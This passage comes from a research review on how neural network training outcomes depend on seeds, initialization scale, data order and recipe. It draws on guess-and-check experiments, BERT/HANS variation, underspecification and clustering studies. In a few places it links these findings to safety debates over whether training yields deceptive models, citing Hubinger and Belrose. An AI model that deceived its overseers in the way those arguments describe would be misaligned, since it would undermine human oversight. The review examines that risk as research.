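One can avoid the Gaussian approximation by drawing actual weights, if the training set is small enough. Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) with an algorithm called Guess and Check, which draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with over 10,000 weights, and between 2 and 32 training images from two classes. The number of draws needed grows quickly with the number of images. Random guessing would label all 32 images correctly about once in four billion tries.

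LeNet can fit the training set and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, but networks with randomly guessed weights that fit the training set did about as well on test images as trained ones. To explain this, Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which says that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more volume than those that don't. On this view, generalization depends mainly on the architecture and less on the optimizer.

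However, they compared guessed and trained networks only within the same narrow range of loss, after normalizing the weights, according to their slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*. Without this grouping by loss, SGD would do much better, because most guessed networks have a higher loss.

Peleg and Hein (*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, 2024) also found a problem with the trained networks. Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, much larger than usual. These weights make the outputs so large that the loss is almost zero as soon as the network classifies the training images correctly, so the gradient nearly vanishes and training stops with the decision boundary still close to those images. Peleg and Hein generated 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 by guessing, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With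 the large initial weights, mean test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guessing. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%.

Guessing gained nothing from the smaller weights. In this kind of network, multiplying all the weights of a layer by a positive constant multiplies the outputs too, and the larger output stays the larger one. So the change of scale left P_B as it was and moved SGD by almost 13 points. No single prior over functions can predict both results, which makes this a clean example of recipe sensitivity. (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) still describes the match between guessing and gradient descent as verified on small variants of MNIST.)

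Peleg and Hein also started SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the data perfectly. Training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, and they ended up about as accurate as networks that SGD had trained from ordinary starting weights. This counts against the idea that SGD behaves like random sampling, since it moved from typical solutions to better ones. It also counts against strong path dependence, at least for accuracy, because the unusual starting point had no visible effect on the result.

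### Whether more data closes the gap

Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 training images and Peleg and Hein used at most 32, which may explain why their results look contradictory. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, investigated the range in between, with 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. Randomly guessed weights would almost never fit that many images, so they estimated how many settings of the weights produce each combination of training and test accuracy. They made this feasible by allowing each weight only two values.

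The method is the Wang–Landau algorithm, which moves randomly through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time. It keeps a running estimate of the number of networks at each combination of training and test accuracy, and is more likely to move to combinations with low estimates. Each time it visits a combination, it raises that combination's estimate. Eventually it visits all combinations about equally often, and the estimates then give their relative volumes. Random sampling would almost certainly land at the test accuracy with the greatest volume among networks that fit all the training data.

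Gradient descent on the full training set beat random sampling in all 18 comparisons across three architectures and two datasets. Its lead was 21 to 30 percentage points with 30 images, 8 to 17 with 300 and 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow, and that this reconciles the earlier results. The trend is clear from 30 to 300 images but less so from 300 to 600, because the lead of mini-batch SGD grew slightly in three of the six cases.

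Other findings fit the idea that volume matters more with more data. Mingard and colleagues saw the correlation between P_SGD and P_B tighten as they increased the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images. Pakman and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues (2026), using larger training sets, mostly found the greatest volume at test scores equal to or better than those of well-tuned SGD. In an early measurement, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) also found that the largest volumes went with very high test accuracy, for a small network that learned to separate two-dimensional spirals. All of these studies except the one by Mingard and colleagues compare accuracies, though, and two methods can reach the same accuracy with different functions.

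### What theory adds

Random sampling can generalize well in principle. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a network of width W and depth D whose weights are uniformly random among all settings that fit n training examples. If a smaller network of width w and depth d could also explain the data, then with high probability the random network's error rate is at most on the order of

w · d · W · D / n

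leaving out logarithmic factors. The reason is that one can build the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, and these copies outweigh the settings that fit the training data but generalize badly. This is a rigorous relative of Hubinger's reply to Belrose and Pope, that simple functions leave more of the weights free. The theorem covers new inputs from the same distribution as the training data, and it describes random sampling only. SGD does not appear in it.

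Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved that gradient descent can also generalize where random sampling fails. They studied matrix factorization, in which a product of weight matrices has to reconstruct an unknown low-rank matrix from a few measurements. As the matrices get wider, Guess and Check deteriorates until it is no better than weights drawn without using the data, while gradient descent from small initial weights still generalizes. Greater depth improves Guess and Check, which generalizes perfectly in the limit. The theorem on width holds for particular activation functions and for networks with none. It is consistent with Madhow and Wang's bound, which also weakens as W grows.

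No direct test is possible for language models. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate that random initial weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a very small language model, about once in 10^(360,000,000) tries. This low probability is not itself evidence against random sampling, because only the relative volumes of different solutions matter. But Scherlis and Belrose (Belrose also wrote the critique of counting arguments with Pope) think it "likely false" that training real networks samples from the Bayesian posterior. They find a weaker claim reasonable: the chance of ending in a given region of low loss is proportional to that region's prior volume, even if training doesn't sample fairly within the region. The weaker claim could be enough for a safety argument if each region contained only one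 kind of model.

### How long training remembers its initial scale

The large initial weights that misled Chiang and colleagues raise a more general question, namely when the starting scale affects the finished network. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, studied it with over 6,250 training runs. They multiplied all the random initial weights by a factor σ, trained the network, and selected the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out data. Their measure of initialization memory is

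Mem = max_σ E_s[m(σ, s)] − min_σ E_s[m(σ, s)]

where m(σ, s) is the test accuracy for scale σ and seed s, and E_s is the average over seeds. In words, it is the average accuracy at the best scale minus the average accuracy at the worst.

The formula averages over seeds before comparing scales, so it does not measure spread across runs. The scale is part of the recipe, and a large value of Mem means that changing the scale alone shifts the outcome distribution.

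In their main experiments, Das and colleagues trained ResNet-9, a nine-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. They tried 25 scales from 0.1 to 2.5, five optimizers and five batch sizes, with ten seeds for each combination. All runs lasted 300 epochs and started at a learning rate of 0.001, which is low for SGD.

At a batch size of 128, plain SGD reached over 99.5% training accuracy at every initialization scale. Its test accuracy fell from about 85% with the smallest initial weights to about 59% with the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. The adaptive optimizers Adam, AdamW and Muon had spreads of 4.3, 4.7 and 4.0 points under the same conditions.

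The obvious objection is that SGD simply hadn't trained for long enough. Das and colleagues extended the SGD runs to 5,000 epochs, and the spread stayed at about 26 points. Larger steps and an L2 penalty, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero, were much more effective:

| Optimizer and settings | Spread at batch size 16 | Spread at batch size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
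| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 9.7 | 23.8 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 4.5 | 8.1 |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, L2 penalty 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 1.6 | 4.3 |

With a well-tuned recipe (learning rate 0.1, momentum, weak weight decay and random data augmentation), the spread at batch size 128 was 0.0 points. This recipe also had the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%. The large spread therefore came from a deliberately poor setup, and practitioners who tune their training would not normally see it.

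Das and colleagues explain these results with clocks that run at different speeds for different kinds of training. Their simplest example is a network with two weights, a and b, that predicts y as a·b·x. Write g for the derivative of the loss with respect to the product ab. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes a by −ηbg and b by −ηag, and multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²g²) · old (a² − b²)

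The imbalance a² − b² is thus a record of the starting weights, and each step erases only a fraction η²g² of it. With very small steps it practically never disappears, however well the network fits the data. An L2 penalty of strength λ shrinks both weights directly and erases the record at a rate proportional to ηλ. Adaptive optimizers rescale the two updates differently, which breaks the near-cancellation and erases it at a rate proportional to η. Summing over all steps, and allowing for the smaller noise of larger batches, gives the proposed clocks:

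- plain SGD: (1/b) Σ ηₖ², where b is now the batch size
- L2 penalty: λ Σ ηₖ
- adaptive optimizers: Σ ηₖ

These clocks explain why the long runs failed. At a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD clock reaches only about 0.0007 after 300 epochs and 0.012 after 5,000. At a batch size of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7 within 300 epochs, and the spread falls to 9.7 points. The original setup would need nearly two million epochs to reach 4.7. The spread also shrank as the L2 clock advanced, from 17.4 points at 0.94 to less than one point at 4.7. When Das and colleagues plotted sensitivity to the initial scale against these clocks instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly coincided. They present the formulas as a way to organize the results, since the derivations cover only networks much simpler than ResNet-9.

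Das and colleagues conclude that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularization that builds up during training, not from the functions that random weights tend to produce. Their results do show that the prior at initialization isn't enough to predict the outcome. ResNet-9 normalizes its internal values, which should cancel most of the effect of σ before training starts, so the untrained networks probably computed much the same mix of functions at every scale. Yet plain SGD trained them to very different accuracies. The zero spread in accuracy under the tuned recipe is weaker evidence about functions, because Das and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary test images and did not estimate P_SGD or P_B. Networks that started from different scales could have the same test accuracy and still disagree out of distribution.

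## Repeated training runs with equal test accuracy and different generalization

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on the same data. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar test sentences, but their accuracy on one kind of unfamiliar sentence ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Hubinger counts this result as a sign of high path dependence.

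### One hundred copies of BERT

The task was natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether the first of two sentences entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me." In the training data, entailed pairs tend to share many words, so a model can do well by answering "entailment" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first.

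McCoy and colleagues tested whether the copies had learned this shortcut using HANS, a test set on which the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor," although both sentences contain the same words. A model that relies on shared words gets every such pair wrong, while random guessing gets half of them right.

All the copies started from the same pretrained BERT. They differed only in the order of the training examples and in the initial weights of a small classifier on top. These are their results on the pairs where every word of the second sentence appears in the first, but the entailment doesn't hold:

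| Kind of pair | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised → The author saw the judge | 9% | 33% | 67% |
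| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge → The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 1% | 4% |

On the familiar test, two copies of the model agreed on the label for 93.1% of the examples on average. On the swapped sentences, the worst copy labeled every pair "entailment" and the best labeled only about a third of them that way, so they disagreed on about 66% of the pairs.

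Copies trained with different seeds were still reasonably consistent on five of the six broad categories in HANS, and all of them failed on passives. Training on these data therefore produced similar behavior across runs in some cases, including some wrong answers, and different behavior in others.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss surface has many local minima that attract training equally, so that small random differences decide where a run ends. They didn't test this explanation. To reduce this variation, they propose models with stronger inductive biases, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence. The ranges in the table don't show whether the copies lie along a continuum or form groups, but Juneja and colleagues later analyzed the same models and found groups.

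### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in systems closer to practical use. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D, the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, almost everyone can still catch the disease, so the number of infected people I changes by

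dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

Early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. Suppose it is 0.1, or growth of about 10% a day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 5 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 fit this. But the first pair implies that about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second implies about 30%. (The numbers are invented for illustration; D'Amour and colleagues show forecasts that differ by orders of magnitude.)

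When fitted by gradient descent, the model gave forecasts that depended on the initial value of D. Drawing this value from a different distribution also changed the distribution of forecasts. The example therefore has both spread across runs and sensitivity to the training recipe.

With underspecification, some models with the same test accuracy fail in new conditions and others don't, so a better model may be available without losing test accuracy. A more familiar reason for failure is that the best possible test score depends on a feature that may be missing in practice. For example, some skin cancer classifiers rely on the ink doctors use to mark suspicious spots. If the ink carries information that the rest of the picture lacks, every well-trained model should use it and fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

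To find out whether models with equal test accuracy generalize differently, D'Amour and colleagues retrained each system several times with a new seed or another small change. They checked that the models scored about the same on ordinary test data, then compared them on stress tests, which check for specific behavior the application needs.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies differed only in their random initialization at fine-tuning. Their scores varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test set. Small test sets give noisier scores, and the new camera had only 287 photographs, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the difference was still significant after allowing for this (p = 0.007). In two of the copies, the predicted probabilities matched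 the actual frequency of disease about equally well for all four familiar cameras, but not for the new one.

Another system uses hospital records to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours in advance. Fifteen models, with five seeds for each of three network types, scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the main measure of accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The scores fell and spread out, although these changes shouldn't much affect a model that relies on the patient's physiology. Two networks that differed only in their seed changed their decisions at mostly different points in the records.

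Some stress tests produced less clear differences. D'Amour and colleagues compared ten skin-condition classifiers across four skin types, and sampling noise could easily explain the variation for three of the four skin types. Among 50 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. The standard deviation was only 0.3 points on photographs with altered brightness and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings.

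The classifiers had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. On average, two classifiers disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of ordinary photographs from the same classes. Part of the increase is probably because the ObjectNet pictures are harder. The classifiers got only 26% of them right, and two classifiers that both misclassify a picture can choose different wrong classes.

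D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS test with 100 fine-tunings of a larger BERT, this time starting from five separate pretraining runs. Ordinary test accuracy barely predicted accuracy on HANS (rank correlation 0.07). HANS accuracy was also nearly unrelated to accuracy on their other language stress tests (correlations from about −0.1 to 0.2). A seed that did well on one kind of unfamiliar input therefore didn't reliably do well on others, so a developer can't pick out a good model with a single stress test.

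The problem persists in recent systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition system built on a language model with about two billion weights. Across six seeds, the word error rate differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on recordings like the training data, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The seed with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on Common Voice. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the system served worst, varied by 4.68 points across seeds.

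All of these runs started from identical weights, with no random initialization. Increasing the training data from 460 to 960 hours and making it more varied reduced the effect of the seed but didn't remove it. Training three times as long on the original data did not reduce the effect.

### Why lucky seeds don't stay lucky

Accuracy on familiar test data also varies noticeably between seeds, but Jordan showed that most of this variation is noise. He did 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs). After 64 epochs, the networks classified 94.42% of the test images correctly on average, and the best run was 1.4 points better than the worst. Researchers often treat a smaller gap as proof that one method beats another.

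Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves to see whether the runs with high test accuracy were really better. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best run on the first half was not above average on the second. After only 4 epochs of training, however, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other, so some of those networks really were better.

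The reason is the near-independence of errors described earlier. Suppose a fraction εᵢ of the runs misclassify image i, and errors on different images are independent. The variance of the error rate on n test images is then

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the 64-epoch networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual figure was 0.149. Only the excess variance can come from real differences in quality between runs, so those differences have a standard deviation of about √(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.034 points (Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033). A lucky run has classified more of the borderline images in one particular test set correctly by chance, which doesn't help it on new images.

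Jordan used the same correction to estimate how much the true accuracy varies in other settings, as opposed to the accuracy on a particular test set:

| Model and training task | Test data | Standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, 4 epochs | Familiar | 0.52 points |
| Small image classifier, 64 epochs | Familiar | 0.033 |
| ImageNet classifier | Familiar | 0.034 |
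| ImageNet classifier | New photographs meant to match the originals | 0.071 |
| ImageNet classifier | Sketches | 0.257 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases | Familiar | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases | Familiar | 2.08 |

Seeds that score well on one test set usually don't keep their advantage on new test data, but BERT-Large is one exception. Its fine-tuning is unstable, and test accuracy can vary by more than 15 points between runs. Fine-tuning it several times and keeping the best model therefore brings a real improvement, whereas with BERT-Base this mostly selects runs that scored well by chance.

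The other exception is shifted data. Between runs, the true accuracy of ImageNet classifiers varied more than seven times as much on sketches as on familiar photographs, and Jordan doesn't know why. The standard deviation on sketches, 0.257 points, is still far smaller than the 17 points that McCoy and colleagues found on swapped sentences. One likely reason is that the swapped sentences all test the same question, which the training data left open, while recognizing sketches involves many questions whose effects can cancel out in the average.

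Jordan's result is also about accuracy, and other properties can vary much more on familiar data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) applies a similar test to certified robustness, which counts the inputs for which the network's answer provably stays the same under any small change. Across only ten seeds, the standard deviation was 28.8%, and the best and worst seeds differed by 83%. Seeds that did well on one set of test data sometimes also did well on another, with correlations of 96.3% and 45.5%, compared with 3.1% in Jordan's experiment. Because the first two correlations differ so much, it is unclear how reliably a robust seed stays robust on other data.

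Jordan's result is consistent with the BERT result, since networks that follow different rules can be equally accurate on data like their training data. But his experiments show that a one-point difference on an ordinary benchmark is poor evidence that two runs learned different things.

### Outcomes that fall into clusters

Hebbar and Hubinger asked whether differing models lie along a spectrum or form distinct clusters. Answering this requires many training runs on a task with known candidate rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A network could therefore classify every training string correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the two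 counts. The two rules disagree on strings like "())(", which has equal counts but is improperly nested.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the strings that separate the rules, one cluster almost always followed the counting rule and another mostly followed the nesting rule. A small third cluster classified these strings by their first symbol alone. These networks can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have misclassified half of the negative examples.

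Li and colleagues suspect that networks in the third cluster have a circuit left over from early training, which they learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. If so, this circuit is an example of the surviving early circuits that Hebbar and Hubinger described. The cluster appeared only among one-layer networks trained without weight decay. Weight decay shrinks the weights during training and may remove such circuits.

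The 270 networks came from 18 recipes with 15 runs each, so the clusters reflect differences between recipes as well as seeds. Depth and weight decay had the largest effects. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while networks with two or three layers could learn either the nesting rule or the counting rule, depending on the recipe and the seed. Weight decay made two-layer networks more likely to check nesting but made three-layer networks more likely to count. If weight decay favors simple rules, which rule is simpler depends on the architecture.

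Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many more runs per recipe to study clusters of outcomes. They trained transformers with 200 seeds at each network size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. As network size increased further, a larger share of runs fell into the successful group.

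Variation across seeds could explain emergent capabilities, which are skills that seem to appear suddenly when developers train a larger model. Developers usually train one model per size, so even if the chance that a model learns a skill rises gradually from 30% to 70%, their results can jump from failure to success at one size. Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy rose smoothly with size for some seeds and jumped for others, all with the same training data and settings.

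In a second task, counting up from one number to another, average accuracy fell over a range of widths before rising again. The successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded, so the average did not represent either the successful or the failed runs well.

Clusters can be an artifact of the metric, because all-or-nothing scoring can make a modest difference between networks look like the difference between failure and success. For example, a 40-digit answer may count as correct only if every digit is right. A network that gets each digit right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right 13% of the time. With a probability of 0.99 per digit, it gets the whole answer right 67% of the time.

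Zhao and colleagues therefore also used a score without a threshold. For each problem, they took the network's loss on its worst digit, then averaged these losses over all problems. The runs still formed two groups, most clearly where successes and failures were about equally common, so the threshold was not the only cause of the split.

They next looked for clusters in Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Pretraining hundreds of copies would have cost too much, so they replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights and continued training. The data mixed news articles with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. They ran 80 reinitializations per mixture with the model of 0.5 billion weights:

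| Share of MMLU questions in the data | Outcome for the 0.5-billion model |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs score near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | All 80 runs score around 25% or above |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the runs near 0% had not learned to answer in the required format. The two groups of runs therefore differ largely in whether the model gives a valid answer, and much less in its knowledge. At a 10% share, the distribution of test loss across runs also had two peaks, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of training loss had only one peak, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have seen no sign of two groups.

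The 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeded consistently at the 10% share, where the smaller model's runs split into clusters, but its own runs split in the same way at lower shares. Increasing model size therefore made the outcome on a given mixture more reliable but didn't eliminate clustering.

Even if all 80 runs succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7% (at 95% confidence). The appendix lists only 20 runs per mixture for the larger model, which would raise that limit to 14%. These experiments also randomized only the last layers, so they don't show how much complete pretraining runs would differ.

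### Which training data make runs agree

In the addition task, the unsuccessful runs failed to learn a rule that works for longer numbers. In other tasks, two complete rules fit the training data, and each run may learn either. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) uses a small artificial version of English to study how the data affect which rule a run learns.

The task is to turn a statement into a question. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on the sentence's structure. A linear rule moves the first auxiliary and produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

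All the question examples in training fit both rules. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait," for instance, the first auxiliary is also the main one. A network could therefore get every question like those in training right with either rule. On test sentences where the rules give different answers, the hierarchical rule scores 100% and the linear rule 0%.

Qin and colleagues also gave the networks two kinds of statements to copy. In a center-embedded sentence, a clause interrupts the main sentence, like "who doesn't sing" above. In a right-branching sentence, the extra clause comes at the end. Copying these statements determined which question rule the networks learned, even though it provided no examples of how to form a question.

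None of the 50 seeds learned the hierarchical rule when trained without any center-embedded sentences, but the networks strongly favored it when all the statements to copy were center-embedded. In Qin and colleagues' explanation, nearby words are enough to predict the next word in a right-branching sentence because the verb comes close to its subject. In a center-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of which subject belongs to which verb, and it can then use the same structure to form questions.

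Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the outcome depend on the seed. It also made some runs unstable. Qin and colleagues tested the networks every 2,000 steps and measured instability as the average change in accuracy from one test to the next:

TV = (1/|T|) Σ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

where Accₜ is the accuracy at test t on sentences that separate the rules, and |T| is the number of tests. Every stable run ended at either 0% or 100%. The unstable runs kept going back and forth between the rules, although their accuracy on familiar questions was steady throughout. The two clusters are clear only if one leaves out these unstable runs.

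If accuracy swings widely during training, stopping a few thousand steps earlier can produce a model that follows a different rule, even with the same seed. Some of the spread between finished models may therefore come from when training stopped. These unstable runs also lack the stable clusters that Hebbar and Hubinger described.

The variety of the data mattered as well. Qin and colleagues counted the distinct grammatical structures among the statements to copy, so that two sentences with the same structure but different words counted once. They kept the number of sentences fixed and used only center-embedded ones:

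- With fewer than 5 structures, training was stable, but the networks memorized. They applied the hierarchical rule to structures from training and failed on new ones.
- With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable and results differed between seeds.
- With 50 or more structures, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

The same three stages appeared when 99% of the statements were right-branching, except that the networks trained on varied data settled on the linear rule. More varied data made runs agree, but not necessarily on the correct rule. A developer who sees the same behavior from every seed therefore can't conclude that it is the intended behavior.

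Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of network size on the same task, with 80 seeds and 90% center-embedded statements. Networks with three layers formed a single group around 70% accuracy. Networks with six layers split, with most runs reaching 100% but some falling to 0%.

This is the opposite of what happened with Qwen at the 10% mixture. A plausible reason is that extra capacity helps a network learn a skill it might otherwise fail to learn, but doesn't favor either of two rules that fit the data equally well. The smaller grammar networks applied neither rule consistently, while the larger ones could fully learn either. Spread across runs therefore doesn't always shrink as models grow. The case of two well-fitting rules is closer to the arguments about deception, which concern models that all perform well in training. But these are small networks trained on artificial sentences, and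 nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for the goals of large models.

### What repeated runs can and can't establish

Kirk pointed out that one clear difference between two runs is enough to establish some path dependence. Finding clusters takes many more runs. If 5% of runs end in a different cluster, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing it, while 80 runs have less than a 2% chance. If only one or two runs end in that cluster, they are hard to distinguish from unusual runs, and the cluster's size remains very uncertain.

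Adding more runs doesn't explain why a particular run turned out as it did. In the BERT experiment, the seed changed both the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples, so the results can't separate their effects. They also don't show whether an early event fixed a run's outcome or whether the outcome could still have changed near the end. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026) proposes that skills appear at unpredictable times because of a bottleneck in learning which words or word fragments the network's attention should focus on. Testing such an explanation requires intervening in training, because counting outcomes can't distinguish it from others.

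The clear splits in these experiments are evidence against the strict view that training always returns the most probable function, but they are compatible with each run drawing a function at random from a fixed prior.

Repeating one recipe also can't show whether a small change to it would alter the distribution of outcomes. Training another thousand copies of BERT would give a more precise estimate of how often this recipe produces each kind of model, but those frequencies might change with a different learning rate. Qin and colleagues did vary the recipe, but mostly by changing the data, and a fixed prior can give different results when conditioned on different data. The weight decay result of Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with a fixed prior, because adding weight decay changed which rule the trained networks tended to follow without changing the architecture, the training data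 or the functions that randomly initialized networks compute.

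## Experiments that vary initialization, data order and earlier training separately

In the experiment with 100 copies of BERT, each seed set both the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples. To separate the two, one can give each its own seed and train a model with every combination of seeds, which statisticians call a crossed design. Ten initializations and ten data orders make a grid of 100 runs, where runs in the same row share initial weights and runs in the same column share a data order.

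The score of the run with initialization i and data order j can then be written as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where μ is the average of the whole grid, aᵢ is how far the average of row i lies from μ, bⱼ is the same for column j, and cᵢⱼ is whatever is left. The variance of the scores is the sum of the variances of a, b and c. If most of it comes from a, some initializations do well with any data order. If most of it comes from c, only the combination matters.

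Suppose a model is trained from two initializations, each with the same two data orders. If the first initialization scores 80 with both orders and the second scores 60 with both, initialization explains all the variation in score. If instead the first scores 80 with the first order and 60 with the second, while the second scores 60 and 80, each initialization and each order averages 70. Knowing only the initialization or only the order then doesn't help predict the score, but knowing both determines it exactly.

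Most studies have enough compute for only one run per combination. In that case, c also includes any randomness that neither seed controls, such as rounding on GPUs. Separating that randomness from the rest of c would require repeating some of the combinations.

### BERT on a grid of seeds

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues introduced this design for fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020). They fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 2,100 times, using a 25 × 25 grid of initialization and data-order seeds for each of three small datasets and a 15 × 15 grid for a larger one. Only the last layer, with 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, started from random values.

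They measured how much the scores varied across the whole grid, and how much they still varied among runs that shared one of the two seeds (the scores here are multiplied by 100):

| Task | Training examples | Standard deviation, all runs | Same initialization | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing paraphrases | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Recognizing entailment | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
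| Judging grammar | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Dodge and colleagues conclude that initialization and data order contribute about equally, and the table shows that neither contributes much alone. On the entailment task, fixing the initialization lowers the variance by about 9% (6.6² is 91% of 6.9²), and fixing the data order lowers it by about 6%. The largest reduction is about 27%, from fixing the data order on the film-review task. Most of the variation therefore comes from the combination of the two or from other noise.

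Some seeds still seem better than others. On each of four tasks, Dodge and colleagues compared the best initialization with the worst and the best data order with the worst, and all eight differences were statistically significant. But the best and worst of 25 seeds will often look different by chance, because there are 300 pairs to choose from. After a strict correction for the number of pairs, only the differences for initialization on the paraphrase task and data order on the film review task remain significant. Comparing tasks gives better evidence. One initialization ranked first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last, which would be unlikely if initial weights had no effect of their own.

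Much of the variation on the small datasets arose because fine-tuning failed in some runs. These runs ended up close to always guessing the most common label, which made the scores on paraphrases and entailment bimodal. Failures were often visible within the first of three epochs, so a developer could stop those runs early. All of these scores come from ordinary validation data, so the grid doesn't show whether successful runs learned different rules.

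### When only the batches differ

A smaller experiment does test out-of-distribution behavior. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects in a picture are identical. They trained each model on one kind of object, such as random squiggles, and tested it on others, such as handwritten characters, colored shapes and photographs of real objects.

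The best model was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that matches images to captions. After fine-tuning on squiggles, its median accuracy over five seeds was 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on each of three unfamiliar kinds of object. Yet one of the five runs did much worse on all three. A convolutional network trained on handwritten characters varied in the same way, with two of its five runs scoring far below the others.

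Tartaglini and colleagues point out that these models start from fixed pretrained weights, so the only randomness was in how the software grouped the examples into batches. They conclude that the order of the examples determines whether a model finds the general rule. (Each model also has a new linear classifier on top, so this holds only if the classifier's initial weights were the same in every run.)

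Five runs are too few to estimate how common the bad outcome is, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. The clear gap appeared on all three unfamiliar kinds of object in only two of the eight combinations of CLIP model and training set. Those two generalized best, and the other six plausibly lacked a clear gap on all three because they rarely produced the general rule. The experiment shows that batch order alone can probably produce bimodal outcomes, but the initialization was fixed, so it can't show how much varying the initialization would have mattered.

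### Pretraining as a lottery

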